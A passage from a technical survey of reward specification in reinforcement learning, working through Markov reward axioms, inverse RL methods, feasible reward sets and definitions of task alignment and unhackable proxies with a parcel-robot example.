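They proved that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, represents the preferences over histories if and only if these five axioms hold:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two lotteries can be compared, even if only to call them equally good |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
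| Independence | Mixing the same chance of C into both A and B does not change which is better |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding a step t in front of two continuations multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 |

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. The fifth is new. If u is the utility of a history and t·A means step t followed by A, it requires

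$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\big(u(A)-u(B)\big)$$

An earlier step can therefore make the rest of the run matter less, but it cannot reverse a preference about it. The corner task breaks this axiom because the operator prefers left at B after keeping left at A, but prefers right at B after keeping right at A. Bowling and colleagues say that Abel and colleagues' mirror-image task breaks the same axiom. They exclude the task with the unreachable state earlier, because they treat policies that produce the same histories as equally good.

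The remaining disagreement is about whether sensible goals obey the axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that the hypothesis leaves out goals with values that cannot be compared or measured on one scale. But the completeness axiom is less of an obstacle for tasks in Zhou and Li's sense, because if the operator has no view on how Patrol and Idle compare, a reward can rank them either way without violating the task.

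Independence is harder to defend. Suppose the robot serves two workshops and the manager judges it by the average deliveries to the worse-served one. Policy X takes all ten parcels to the first workshop, policy Y takes all ten to the second, and policy Z tosses a coin each morning to choose between them. The worse-served workshop gets nothing under X or Y but an average of five parcels under Z, so the manager ranks Z first. Under any reward, Z's utility is the average of the other two, so it cannot exceed both. Skalse and Abate proved more generally that if a task combines several rewards, a single Markov reward reproduces its ranking of policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of those rewards. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes a related argument about animals, whose drives it treats as minimum requirements instead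 of quantities to maximise.

However, Skalse and Abate require the reward to reproduce the order of all policies, which makes some tasks look harder than they are. Suppose the goal is to average at least five deliveries a day, with no credit for doing better. Their theorem rules out a matching Markov reward because every policy that meets the target would have to tie. But a reward of 1 per delivery ranks every policy that meets the target above every policy that misses it, which is all the range version requires. The workshop task has no suitable Markov reward even by this looser standard, because if only Z is acceptable, Z must still rank above both X and Y.

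### Adding memory, and what it costs

A common reply to the corner task is that the state contains too little information. If the state at B also included which side the robot kept at A, the operator could give a reward of 1 for repeating the choice and 0 for switching. Both acceptable policies would then score 1 and the others 0.

Bowling and colleagues show that a reward can always represent preferences that satisfy the first four axioms if it may depend on the whole history. For a history h followed by a step t, the reward is the change in utility:

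$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$$

These changes add up to the utility of the full run, but computing them can require a complete memory of the run. With 4 actions and 20 steps, there are more than a trillion possible action sequences, and a learner can practise on only a tiny fraction of them.

Reward machines are a more compact form of memory. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) attaches a small automaton to the environment. The automaton changes state when certain events occur, and its state helps determine the reward. For the corners, it only has to store "left" or "right". The agent should choose its actions based on both the machine's state and its own surroundings. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) uses the same approach, adding the state of a perfect reward machine to the agent's observations, which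 makes the environment Markovian again.

An ordinary reward machine is a finite automaton and can't count without limit, so it can't base a reward on how many times the robot has visited a place. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, replace the automaton with a language that has built-in memory and can express such conditions. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) adds random rewards to reward machines, which originally allowed only fixed ones.

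Memory also helps with some attitudes to risk. A cautious designer may prefer a guaranteed total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. The usual way to model this is to apply a curved function, such as the square root, to the total reward. Skalse and Abate proved that no Markov reward can reproduce the effect of such a function across all conceivable trajectories when the discount factor is at least 0.5, because any two Markov rewards that rank these trajectories in the same order give totals that differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. They note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where each state already shows how the agent got there.

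Bowling and colleagues give an example in which the agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1 and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. A designer who strongly dislikes variation wants the agent to choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. The agent can do this only if its state includes the first reward. According to Abel and Ho, Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025) augment the state in this way to handle goals such as keeping the total within a given range.

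Every extra fact in the state enlarges the learning problem. Remembering one choice turns the four corner policies into eight, because the robot has a separate decision at B for each side it could have kept at A. Twenty yes-or-no facts can multiply the number of states by about a million. Memory also doesn't solve the problem with the workshop task, because even if rewards depend on the whole history, the utility of a coin toss is still the average of its outcomes' utilities.

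Memory also doesn't help with what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. One example is that the agent should always be able to return to its starting state. In a known warehouse, a designer can list the states with no way back and penalise them, but the list becomes wrong if someone installs a one-way door. Skalse and Abate proved that for any one environment, some Markov reward expresses a given modal task, but that no single Markov reward expresses it in all environments unless the modal part makes no real difference. They argue that separate rewards for each environment aren't good enough, since the point of reinforcement learning is to work in environments nobody has fully described. This objection matters little for a robot that will stay in one well-mapped warehouse.

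Skalse and Abate point out that most algorithms that learn rewards search only among Markov rewards. If no Markov reward expresses the task, extra demonstrations will not produce one, and someone has to decide what history the state should include. The demonstrations may not help with that decision. For example, if an expert always keeps left, the demonstrations don't show that the choice at the first corner matters at the second.

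## What it means for a reward to fit the demonstrations

A reward function fits the demonstrations if no policy does much better under it than the expert. The expert's regret measures this, and a regret of zero is a perfect fit. For the parcel robot:

| | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility of any policy | 10 | 10 | 13 | 10.8 |
| Expert's utility | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10.8 |
| **Expert's regret** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

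Only r2 fails to fit, and more recordings of Expert would not change that.

### How the main methods measure fit

Ng and Russell expressed a perfect fit as a list of conditions. Let Q(s, a) be the utility of taking action a once in state s and following the expert from then on. The expert is optimal if and only if

$$Q(s,\pi_E(s))\ge Q(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

where $\pi_E(s)$ is the expert's action. With known transition probabilities, Q is linear in the rewards, so a linear program can search for rewards that satisfy the conditions. There are usually many. Ng and Russell preferred the one with the largest gap between the expert's action and the next best, added up over the states. They also had to limit the size of the rewards, because doubling a reward doubles every gap.

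Zhou and Li summarise this approach as maximising $U_r(E)-\max_\pi U_r(\pi)$, where $E$ stands for the demonstrations. This difference is the negative of the expert's regret. It can't exceed zero if the maximum is taken over a set of policies that includes the expert's own, so it measures how well the reward fits the demonstrations but not how far the expert outperforms other policies.

Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, allows for an imperfect expert. If actions have certain outcomes, it assumes that the probability of a run is proportional to $e^{R}$, where R is the run's total reward. The algorithm then looks for the reward that makes the recordings most probable. If the parcel robot's four runs were the only possible ones, their probabilities would be:

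| | Expert | Shortcut | Patrol | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 50% | 50% | 0.002% | 0.002% |
| r2 | 12% | 0.004% | 88% | 0.004% |
| r3 | 95% | 0.03% | 4.7% | 0.0002% |
| r4 | 69% | 31% | 0.004% | 0.001% |

Zhou and Li write the objective as $U_r(E)-\max_\pi\,(U_r(\pi)+H(\pi))$, where H is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random it is. In this example, the objective is the logarithm of the probability in the Expert column. A perfect fit now means that the expert's policy, including its randomness, maximises the sum of reward and entropy.

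A third group of methods trains a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's. The learner in turn tries to fool it. Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced this method in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, or GAIL. As *Learning Sparse Rewarded Tasks from Sub-Optimal Demonstrations* (2020) explains, the best discriminator for a given learner is

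$$D(s,a)=\frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_E(s,a)+d_\pi(s,a)}$$

where $d_E$ and $d_\pi$ are the frequencies with which the expert and the learner visit the pair. If the expert visits a pair three times as often, D is 0.75. Once the learner matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the finished discriminator is therefore useless as a reward, because it gives every action the same score.

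This doesn't matter for GAIL, which aims to learn a policy. Ho and Ermon proved that if nothing restricts the choice of reward, maximum-entropy IRL followed by reinforcement learning gives the learner exactly the expert's occupancy measure. In their proof, the inferred rewards are set so that the learner gains nothing by visiting any state-action pair more or less often than the expert does. They asked why anyone should go to the trouble of learning a reward function if the aim is only to imitate.

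### A reward made from the expert's own actions

Fu and colleagues did want a reward function. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), builds one into the discriminator:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

Here f is the learned reward and π is the learner's policy. Three steps give the ideal value of f:

1. Training ends when the learner behaves like the expert, so $\pi=\pi_E$.
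2. The best discriminator then has D = 1/2 everywhere.
3. D is 1/2 only if the two terms in the denominator are equal, so $e^{f(s,a)}=\pi_E(a\mid s)$, and therefore $f(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$.

The ideal learned reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it. If an expert turns left 90% of the time and right 10% of the time, turning left has a reward of −0.105 and turning right has a reward of −2.303, whatever the expert's reason for turning. The same reward can be obtained through behaviour cloning, by estimating the expert's action probabilities and taking their logarithms.

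Training on this reward leads back to the expert. With the entropy bonus, a learner's expected score in each state is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_E(a\mid s)-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]\le 0$$

and it reaches zero only if the learner copies the expert's probabilities exactly. The parcel robot's expert never randomises, so each of its actions earns log 1 = 0 and every other action earns minus infinity. (A neural network would output a large negative number instead.) Shortcut, Patrol and Idle all depart from the expert's route at some point, so they tie at minus infinity. This reward fits perfectly, but it encodes the expert and nothing more.

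Fu and colleagues call such a reward "entangled" because its score for each action depends on what the best policy does in the training environment. They therefore split f into a state-only reward g(s) and a shaping term $\gamma h(s')-h(s)$. They proved that g recovers the true reward, up to an added constant, if the true reward also depends only on the state, each action has a deterministic outcome and the transitions satisfy a further technical condition. The proof assumes an expert who is optimal in the maximum-entropy sense. Restricting the reward to states would not by itself distinguish deliveries from steps along the path, because being on the path is also part of the state.

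### A perfect fit is cheap

A reward of zero for every action fits any demonstrations perfectly. Every policy then has a utility of zero, so no policy beats the expert's, whatever the expert did. The zero reward also satisfies all of Ng and Russell's conditions, with equality. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes the constant reward as a pathological case. It also gives another trivial solution, the reward described earlier that rewards only following one given policy, in this case the expert's.

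Both the margin and maximum entropy rule out the zero reward. Under it, the expert has no lead and each of the four parcel runs has a probability of 25%, far below the 95% that r3 gives the expert's run. But infinitely many rewards still fit perfectly, including r3 multiplied by any positive number and the sum of r3 and r4.

### The set of all rewards that fit

Metelli and colleagues proposed in 2021 that an algorithm should stop looking for a single answer and describe all of them. The feasible set contains every reward under which the expert is optimal:

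$$\mathcal{R}_E=\{\,r:\ \max_\pi U_r(\pi)-U_r(\pi_E)=0\,\}$$

For the parcel robot, Expert is optimal if the reward for a path step is not negative and the reward for a delivery is at least twice as large. In the drawing of rewards as arrows, the rewards that meet both conditions form a wedge. The zero reward is at its tip, r1 is on one edge, r3 and r4 are inside, and r2 is outside.

Any reward in the wedge can explain the expert, but *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) notes that another policy may be optimal, nearly optimal or very bad, depending on which feasible reward one picks. Shortcut, for example, gets 10 out of a possible 10 under r1, 10 out of 10.8 under r4, and 5 out of 13 under r3.

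The feasible set is also hard to estimate. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) prove in *Reward Compatibility* that an algorithm may need to see the expert's action in every state, even when rewards and transitions have a simple linear form. A version of their proof uses a machine that receives one item per run, from 1,000 equally common kinds, and accepts or rejects it. The algorithm considers only rewards that give the same amount θ for accepting any item and zero for rejecting it. If the expert accepts everything, any θ of zero or more fits. If the expert rejects one kind of item, only θ = 0 fits, because accepting everything is optimal when θ is positive and rejecting everything is optimal when θ is negative. An algorithm that has seen only acceptances can't tell which case it is in until it has seen the expert's decision on all 1,000 kinds.

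Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a graded measure of incompatibility, the expert's regret. If θ = 1 and the expert rejects one kind of item, the regret is only 0.001, so the reward is nearly compatible. In their own example, an expert chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. The feasible set excludes both a reward of 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for the cake, and a reward of 0 for the muffin and 1 for the cake, but the expert's regret is 0.01 under the first and 1 under the second.

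The graded test accepts every reward for which the expert's regret is at most a threshold Δ. This gives a candidate set, which grows as Δ increases and equals the feasible set at Δ = 0. Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, tests one reward at a time:

1. Explore the environment, without using the reward, well enough to estimate the best possible utility under any reward.
2. Estimate the expert's utility by averaging the total reward of the recordings.
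3. Subtract the second estimate from the first and compare the result with Δ.

If the estimated regret is within ε of the true regret, the algorithm can misclassify only rewards whose true regret is within ε of the threshold. In the linear setting, the amount of exploration needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states, which is a practical advantage over the feasible set.

A badly fitting reward can still pass the threshold if it is small enough. For example, dividing r2 by 100 cuts the expert's regret from 2 to 0.02 without changing the order of any policies. Lazzati and colleagues keep rewards between −1 and 1, but this excludes only large rewards. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* also analyses a multiplicative version of compatibility. A ratio would avoid the scaling problem here, because Expert gets 80% of the best utility under r2 however r2 is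 scaled.

Lazzati and colleagues take the same approach to an imperfect expert. If the expert's regret under the true reward lies in a known range, a reward fits perfectly when the expert's regret under it also lies in that range. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) also uses feasible sets for this case. If perfect behaviour remains a possibility, allowing for mistakes can enlarge the feasible set but cannot shrink it.

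### What unlimited data leave open

Suppose the algorithm knows the environment and the expert's exact policy in every state. What it can then infer depends on how it assumes the expert chooses actions. Skalse and Abate analyse three models:

| Model of the demonstrator | How it acts | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Takes only the best actions | Any change that preserves the optimal policies, and sometimes more |
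| Maximum-entropy | Makes the best trade-off between reward and randomness | Potential shaping and redistribution over next states |
| Boltzmann-rational | Takes action a with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$ | Potential shaping and redistribution over next states |

In the last row, Q\*(s, a) is the utility of taking action a and behaving perfectly afterwards, and β determines how strongly the demonstrator favours better actions. A maximum-entropy demonstrator instead takes its own future randomness into account. In Skalse and Abate's example, someone who expects to make mistakes may choose a direct train over a slightly faster route with several connections.

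The result for an optimal demonstrator assumes that the demonstrator takes every optimal action some of the time. If it always takes the same optimal action when several are available, even the set of optimal policies remains uncertain. For example, the parcel expert always follows the marked path, which is consistent with both r1, where the shortcut is equally good, and r4, where the shortcut is slightly worse.

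The other two models are much more informative. Potential shaping and redistribution don't change the order of policies in the original environment, so unlimited data from either demonstrator are enough to determine that order completely. Skalse and Abate call the remaining ambiguity unproblematic for this use. An algorithm that assumes the wrong β or entropy weight infers the wrong scale for the reward but still orders the policies correctly.

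Cao and colleagues give an explicit formula for the maximum-entropy case. If λ is the weight on entropy, the rewards that produce an observed policy π are exactly those of the form

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')]$$

where v can assign any number to each state. With 100 states and 4 actions there are 400 unknown rewards. The policy fixes 300 of these degrees of freedom, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one. The other 100 are the values of v.

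Setting v = 0 and λ = 1 gives the AIRL reward, $\log\pi(a\mid s)$. This reward therefore ranks all policies correctly in the original environment if the expert really is a maximum-entropy demonstrator, even though it records only the expert's action probabilities. This works because such an expert makes worse mistakes less often. Under r4, the expert would take the shortcut in 31% of runs and patrol in about one run in 26,000, so we can infer that Shortcut is better than Patrol. We couldn't infer this from an expert who never leaves the path.

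The guarantee therefore depends on having the right model of the demonstrator and enough data to measure rare mistakes. It doesn't extend to a changed environment, although Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose these environments to reduce the number of demonstrations needed in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

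### Choosing among perfect fits

When several rewards fit perfectly, an algorithm needs a rule for choosing one. The table compares r1, r3 and r4 by margin and by the maximum-entropy criterion. The margin is the expert's lead in utility over the runner-up policy, and a reward's range is the difference between its highest and lowest policy utilities.

| | r1 | r3 | r4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over the runner-up | 0 | 3 | 0.8 |
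| Lead divided by the range | 0 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Probability of Expert's run | 50% | 95% | 69% |
| The same, with each reward rescaled to a range of 10 | 50% | 91% | 68% |

r3 fits best in all four rows, but it will turn out to be the wrong choice. More recordings increase r3's advantage. Under maximum entropy with the original scales, 20 recordings of Expert are about 600 times as probable given r3 as given r4.

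The maximum-entropy criterion does depend on the scale. If we give each reward a range of 1, all three probabilities are close to 37%, and r4 is only negligibly ahead. At larger scales, the runner-up gets nearly all the probability that Expert's run doesn't, so the criterion becomes the margin rule again.

An algorithm that could choose any weights for deliveries and path steps would pick 10 per delivery and 1 per path step, which is not exactly r3. These weights give the expert the largest lead relative to the range, with scores of 18 for Expert, 10 for Shortcut, 10 for Patrol and 0 for Idle. Maximising the expert's lead lowers the scores of all its close rivals together, whether or not they deliver the parcel.

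Taking the middle of the feasible set doesn't help either. The arrow halfway between the two edges of the wedge makes a delivery worth about 4.2 path steps and ranks the four policies in the same order as r3. The middle also depends on the units, so counting path steps in pairs would move it.

A preference for simple rewards does better here. r1 has one non-zero weight, so a rule that minimises the number of non-zero weights selects it. But the result depends on which features the designer lists. If "deliveries plus one fifth of path steps" were a single feature, r3 would need only one weight and r1 would need two. That feature is contrived, but a neural network's features needn't correspond to deliveries and path steps either.

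Bayesian methods start from a prior, which assigns a probability to each reward before any data arrive. If the expert is optimal, every recording will show Expert under both r3 and r4, so no number of recordings can change the odds between them. If an optimal expert chose at random between policies that tie under r1, each recording of Expert would halve the odds of r1 relative to r3 and r4, and ten would reduce them by a factor of about 1,000. The algorithm would then treat the expert's habit as evidence that the shortcut is worse.

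A more recent approach is to use a mathematical convention to pick one of the rewards that fit the demonstrations, and to study how well finite data recover it. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares criterion to pick the reward and proves bounds on the estimation error. Such a convention makes the answer unique, so different researchers with enough data would agree on it, but their agreement would not be evidence that the expert was pursuing that reward.

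## What it means for a reward to be aligned with the task

Whether a reward suits the task depends on which policies the operator would accept, including policies that nobody has demonstrated. Zhou and Li start from the lowest utility that any acceptable policy gets under a reward r:

$$\underline U_r=\min_{\pi\in\Pi_{\text{acc}}}U_r(\pi)$$

They call r task-aligned if every unacceptable policy falls strictly below this threshold:

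$$U_r(\pi)<\underline U_r\quad\text{for every }\pi\notin\Pi_{\text{acc}}$$

Any other reward is task-misaligned. The condition is the same as the range version of Abel and colleagues. Under an aligned reward, one utility works as a pass mark that separates success from failure. For the parcel robot's four policies:

| | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest utility of an acceptable policy | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
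| Highest utility of an unacceptable policy | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| **Task-aligned?** | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Upper threshold (explained below) | 10 | 0 | 13 | 10.8 |

### The upper threshold

The lower threshold ignores how the task orders the acceptable policies among themselves. Zhou and Li add a second threshold that accounts for this order. Any policy's utility splits all the policies into two groups, those with lower utility and those with at least as much. The split respects the task if no policy in the lower group ranks above any policy in the upper group in the task's order. The upper threshold, $\overline U_r$, is the highest utility at which the split respects the task.

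Under r4, a split at Expert's utility of 10.8 works because Shortcut ranks no higher than Expert. If the operator preferred Shortcut to Expert, this split would fail and the upper threshold would drop to 10. Under r1, Expert and Shortcut tie, so both thresholds are 10.

An aligned reward's upper threshold is at least as high as its lower threshold. Splitting the policies at the lower threshold puts all the unacceptable policies and no others in the lower group, and by the definition of a task, no unacceptable policy ranks above an acceptable one. Any policy that reaches the upper threshold is therefore acceptable.

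In the parcel example, a wider gap between the two thresholds doesn't mean that a reward follows the task's order more closely, although Zhou and Li treat a wide gap as a sign of this for aligned rewards. r1 puts no policy out of order, but its gap is zero. r4 has a gap of 0.8 only because it separates two policies that the operator ranks equally. A lemma in Zhou and Li's appendix states that a reward is misaligned if its upper threshold is no higher than its lower one, but r1 is a counterexample for the case where the two are equal. The upper threshold alone can't detect misalignment. Under r3 it is 13, the highest utility available, because no policy outranks Expert.

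Their Proposition 1 compares two rewards, a and b, by their top groups, meaning the policies that reach each reward's upper threshold. Suppose a's top group is a proper part of b's. Then a's top group contains some policy π₁, and the rest of b's top group contains some policy π₂, such that

- the task ranks π₂ no higher than π₁, and so does a
- b gives π₂ at least as much utility as π₁.

Otherwise b would place all of a's top group above the rest of its own, and b's threshold could be higher. (The printed statement lets π₁ and π₂ be the same policy, which makes it trivially true. The proof uses the stronger version given here.)

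For example, suppose r6 gives 10 per delivery and subtracts 0.1 per path step, and the operator now slightly prefers Expert to Shortcut. r4's top group contains only Expert, but r6's contains both. The proposition implies that r6 gives Shortcut at least as much utility as Expert, and the utilities are 10 for Shortcut and 9.2 for Expert. A smaller top group is therefore some evidence of a better order near the top. This evidence is weak because the proposition also allows ties, and a tie may be what the operator wants.

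### One weight separates fit from alignment

Suppose a reward function gives w per delivery and 1 per path step, with w positive. Expert then has utility w + 8, Shortcut has w, Patrol has 10 and Idle has 0.

Expert is optimal when w + 8 is at least 10, so the reward fits the demonstrations perfectly when w ≥ 2. The reward is aligned only if both delivering policies score higher than both of the others. The lower-scoring delivering policy gets w and the higher-scoring of the other two gets 10, so the reward is aligned only when w > 10.

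| w | Expert | Shortcut | Patrol | Idle | Expert's regret | Aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 5 (r3) | 13 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 10 | 18 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 11 | 19 | 11 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 100 (r4 times 10) | 108 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

When w is from 2 to 10, the reward fits perfectly but is misaligned. The two limits differ because fit depends on how Patrol compares with Expert, while alignment also depends on how Patrol compares with Shortcut, which the operator accepts but the expert doesn't use, so it appears in no recording. If the operator accepted only Expert, the reward would be aligned whenever w exceeded 2, and the two conditions would differ only at the tie, where w = 2.

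The size of the expert's lead doesn't determine whether the reward is aligned. The lead is w − 2 for w between 2 and 10, and 8 for larger w. Weights of 10 and 1 gave the expert the largest lead relative to the range, but they just miss alignment because Shortcut ties with Patrol. The middle of the feasible set, at about w = 4.2, misses by much more.

### Aligned rewards that do not fit

r6 shows that a reward can be aligned without fitting. Shortcut gets 10 and Expert 9.2, while Idle gets 0 and Patrol −1. Both delivering policies are ahead, but the expert's regret is 0.8. An algorithm that insists on zero regret would discard r6 and keep r3.

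| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Fits perfectly** | r1, r4 | r3 |
| **Does not fit** | r6 | r2 |

The expert's regret can be large under an aligned reward. If each path step carries a penalty of 1.2, Expert's utility falls to 0.4, still above Idle's 0, but its regret is 9.6. Zhou and Li therefore look for rewards under which the expert does well but need not be optimal.

The demonstrator's own reward can also be misaligned. Suppose the person steering the robot enjoys keeping to the marked path, and r3 is the reward this person maximises. The best policy under r3 is Expert, which the operator accepts, but r3 ranks Patrol above Shortcut. An IRL algorithm that recovered r3 exactly would solve the identification problem but still produce a misaligned reward. Zhou and Li acknowledge this possibility, and it is one of their reasons for considering several rewards instead of one.

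They also give a test that uses the expert's reward, $r_E$, to calculate the regret of the policy that is optimal under a learned reward. If this regret exceeds $\max_\pi U_{r_E}(\pi)-\underline U_{r_E}$, the policy does worse under $r_E$ than every acceptable policy, so it is unacceptable and the learned reward is misaligned. If $r_E$ is r4, the limit is 10.8 − 10 = 0.8, and Patrol fails with a regret of 9.8. If $r_E$ is r3, the limit is 13 − 5 = 8, and Patrol passes with a regret of 3. A pass is therefore informative only if the expert's reward is aligned.

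A constant reward fits any demonstrations, but it places no policy strictly below the threshold, so it is misaligned unless every policy is acceptable. If every policy is acceptable, all rewards are aligned and no learning is needed.

### When an aligned reward exists

A policy's utility is the inner product of its occupancy measure and the reward. Writing c for the lower threshold, an aligned reward has to satisfy

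$$\eta^\pi\cdot r\ge c\ \text{ for acceptable }\pi,\qquad \eta^\pi\cdot r<c\ \text{ for unacceptable }\pi$$

The points that satisfy the first inequality form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. An aligned reward therefore exists only if some half-space contains all the acceptable policies and none of the unacceptable ones. In the two-dimensional drawing of the parcel policies, the boundary is a straight line and the reward is an arrow perpendicular to it.

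This rules out any task in which two policies are acceptable but a mixture of them is not. Suppose the robot can park overnight at dock A or dock B. The night staff accept either, provided they know where to find it, so a robot that tosses a coin each evening is unacceptable. The coin-tossing policy's utility is

$$U_r(\text{coin})=\tfrac12U_r(A)+\tfrac12U_r(B)\ge\underline U_r$$

because an average can't be lower than both of its parts. No reward puts the coin-tosser below the pass mark.

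Linear temporal logic, a language for stating conditions on a run such as "eventually reach the dock", can express some tasks that no Markov reward can. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the mirror image of the corner task as an example. When nothing is random, a formula in this language can only sort policies into two classes, so it can mark some policies as acceptable but can't rank them in detail.

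A mixture of unacceptable policies can also rule out an aligned reward if the mixture is acceptable, as in the workshop task. Minimum requirements can create such mixtures. Suppose the robot must deliver on at least 90% of runs and average no more than 4 path steps, so that people can use the path. One policy delivers too rarely, taking the shortcut on 85% of runs and idling on the rest. Another always delivers but averages 4.5 path steps, which is too many. A robot that follows the second policy on two thirds of its runs and the first on one third delivers 95% of the time and averages 3 path steps. It meets both requirements, but its utility can't exceed that of both failing policies, so no aligned reward exists. A single minimum requirement defines a half-space, but the region that meets two requirements usually has a corner, which no single flat boundary can match. Skalse and Abate proved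 a related result for objectives that rank policies by the number of minimum requirements they meet.

Zhou and Li's earlier preprint contains a task with a similar problem. The robot must visit each of two states with a probability of at least 1/2 within five steps. The policies differ only in their probability of choosing a certain action, which Zhou and Li calculate must be between 1/2 and 125/178 (about 0.70) for a policy to succeed. If rewards accumulate over a run with no time limit, utility can't rise and then fall as this probability increases, so no Markov reward can rank the successful policies above both those with lower probabilities and those with higher ones.

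### The choice of policies to compare

The definition applies to a stated set of policies, and changing that set can change whether a reward is aligned. r4 is aligned when the robot has only four policies. Suppose the robot can also mix them, and the operator accepts any policy that delivers on at least 90% of runs. A robot that takes the shortcut on 90% of runs and otherwise idles is acceptable, with a utility of 9 under r4. A robot that follows Expert on 89% of runs and otherwise patrols is unacceptable, but its utility is about 9.7, so r4 is misaligned for this larger set of policies.

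Every other reward that gives even slight credit for path steps is also misaligned. The acceptable and unacceptable policies meet along the whole line of policies that deliver on exactly 90% of runs, so the boundary of the half-space has to be that line. Therefore, only r1 and rewards that rank all the policies as r1 does are aligned.

Few operators care much about the difference between 89% and 90%. If we leave out the borderline policies and compare only those that deliver on at least 90% of runs with those that deliver on at most 80%, r4 is aligned again. Its lowest acceptable utility is 9 and its highest unacceptable utility is 8.84. r3 still fails by a wide margin, since its lowest acceptable utility is 4.5 and its highest unacceptable utility is 12.4.

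The earlier preprint's definition is much less strict than the 2024 one, and it explicitly allows for borderline policies. A reward is aligned if every policy in some band at the top of the utility range succeeds. Any band in which every policy fails must lie below it, and policies with utilities between the two bands may succeed or fail. For the 90% task, every policy with a utility of at least 9.82 under r4 succeeds, and every policy below 9 fails. But r3 also qualifies, with success from 12.7 upwards and failure below 4.5. According to a lemma in the preprint, a reward inferred by IRL is misaligned in this sense exactly when its optimal policy fails.

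### Does it matter how a reward ranks policies nobody will use?

There is a reasonable case for the weaker definition. If a robot trained on r3 stays in the same warehouse and training finds the best policy, it will deliver every parcel, and r3's ranking of Patrol above Shortcut will never affect anything.

The case weakens if some policies may become unavailable. Under an aligned reward, every acceptable policy that remains still has higher utility than every unacceptable one, so the best remaining policy is acceptable as long as any acceptable policy is left. A misaligned reward can't guarantee this, because it gives some unacceptable policy at least as much utility as some acceptable one. If only those two remain, the unacceptable policy is optimal, as happens with r3 when a pallet blocks Expert's route. The 2024 definition is therefore exactly the condition a reward must meet to guarantee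 an acceptable outcome whichever policies are lost, provided an acceptable one remains.

It doesn't guarantee alignment when the robot gains new policies. If longer runs allow a patrol of 120 path steps, that patrol gets 12 under r4, more than Expert's 10.8, but still gets nothing under r1. An engineer who moves a reward to a larger warehouse has to check alignment again, even if the reward worked well in the old one.

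The ranking also matters because training is imperfect, a point Skalse and Abate emphasise. With the original four policies, a learner is sure to deliver under r3 only if its utility exceeds 10, which is 77% of the maximum. Under r4, its utility only has to exceed 1, or 9% of the maximum. A learner that has already found Shortcut can also get worse at the task under r3, because switching to Patrol raises its utility from 5 to 10.

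This risk changes gradually, but under the definition a reward is either aligned or not. At w = 9.9 the learner has to exceed 56% of the maximum utility, and at w = 10.1 it has to exceed 55%, yet only the second reward is aligned. An acceptable optimum may be enough for a robot with a fixed set of routes, reliable training and a trial run before use, but a reward that engineers intend to reuse needs the stricter condition.

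### Unhackability, regret and the expert's true reward

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when it is safe to train on a proxy, a reward that stands in for the true one. They call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the true reward ranks them the other way.

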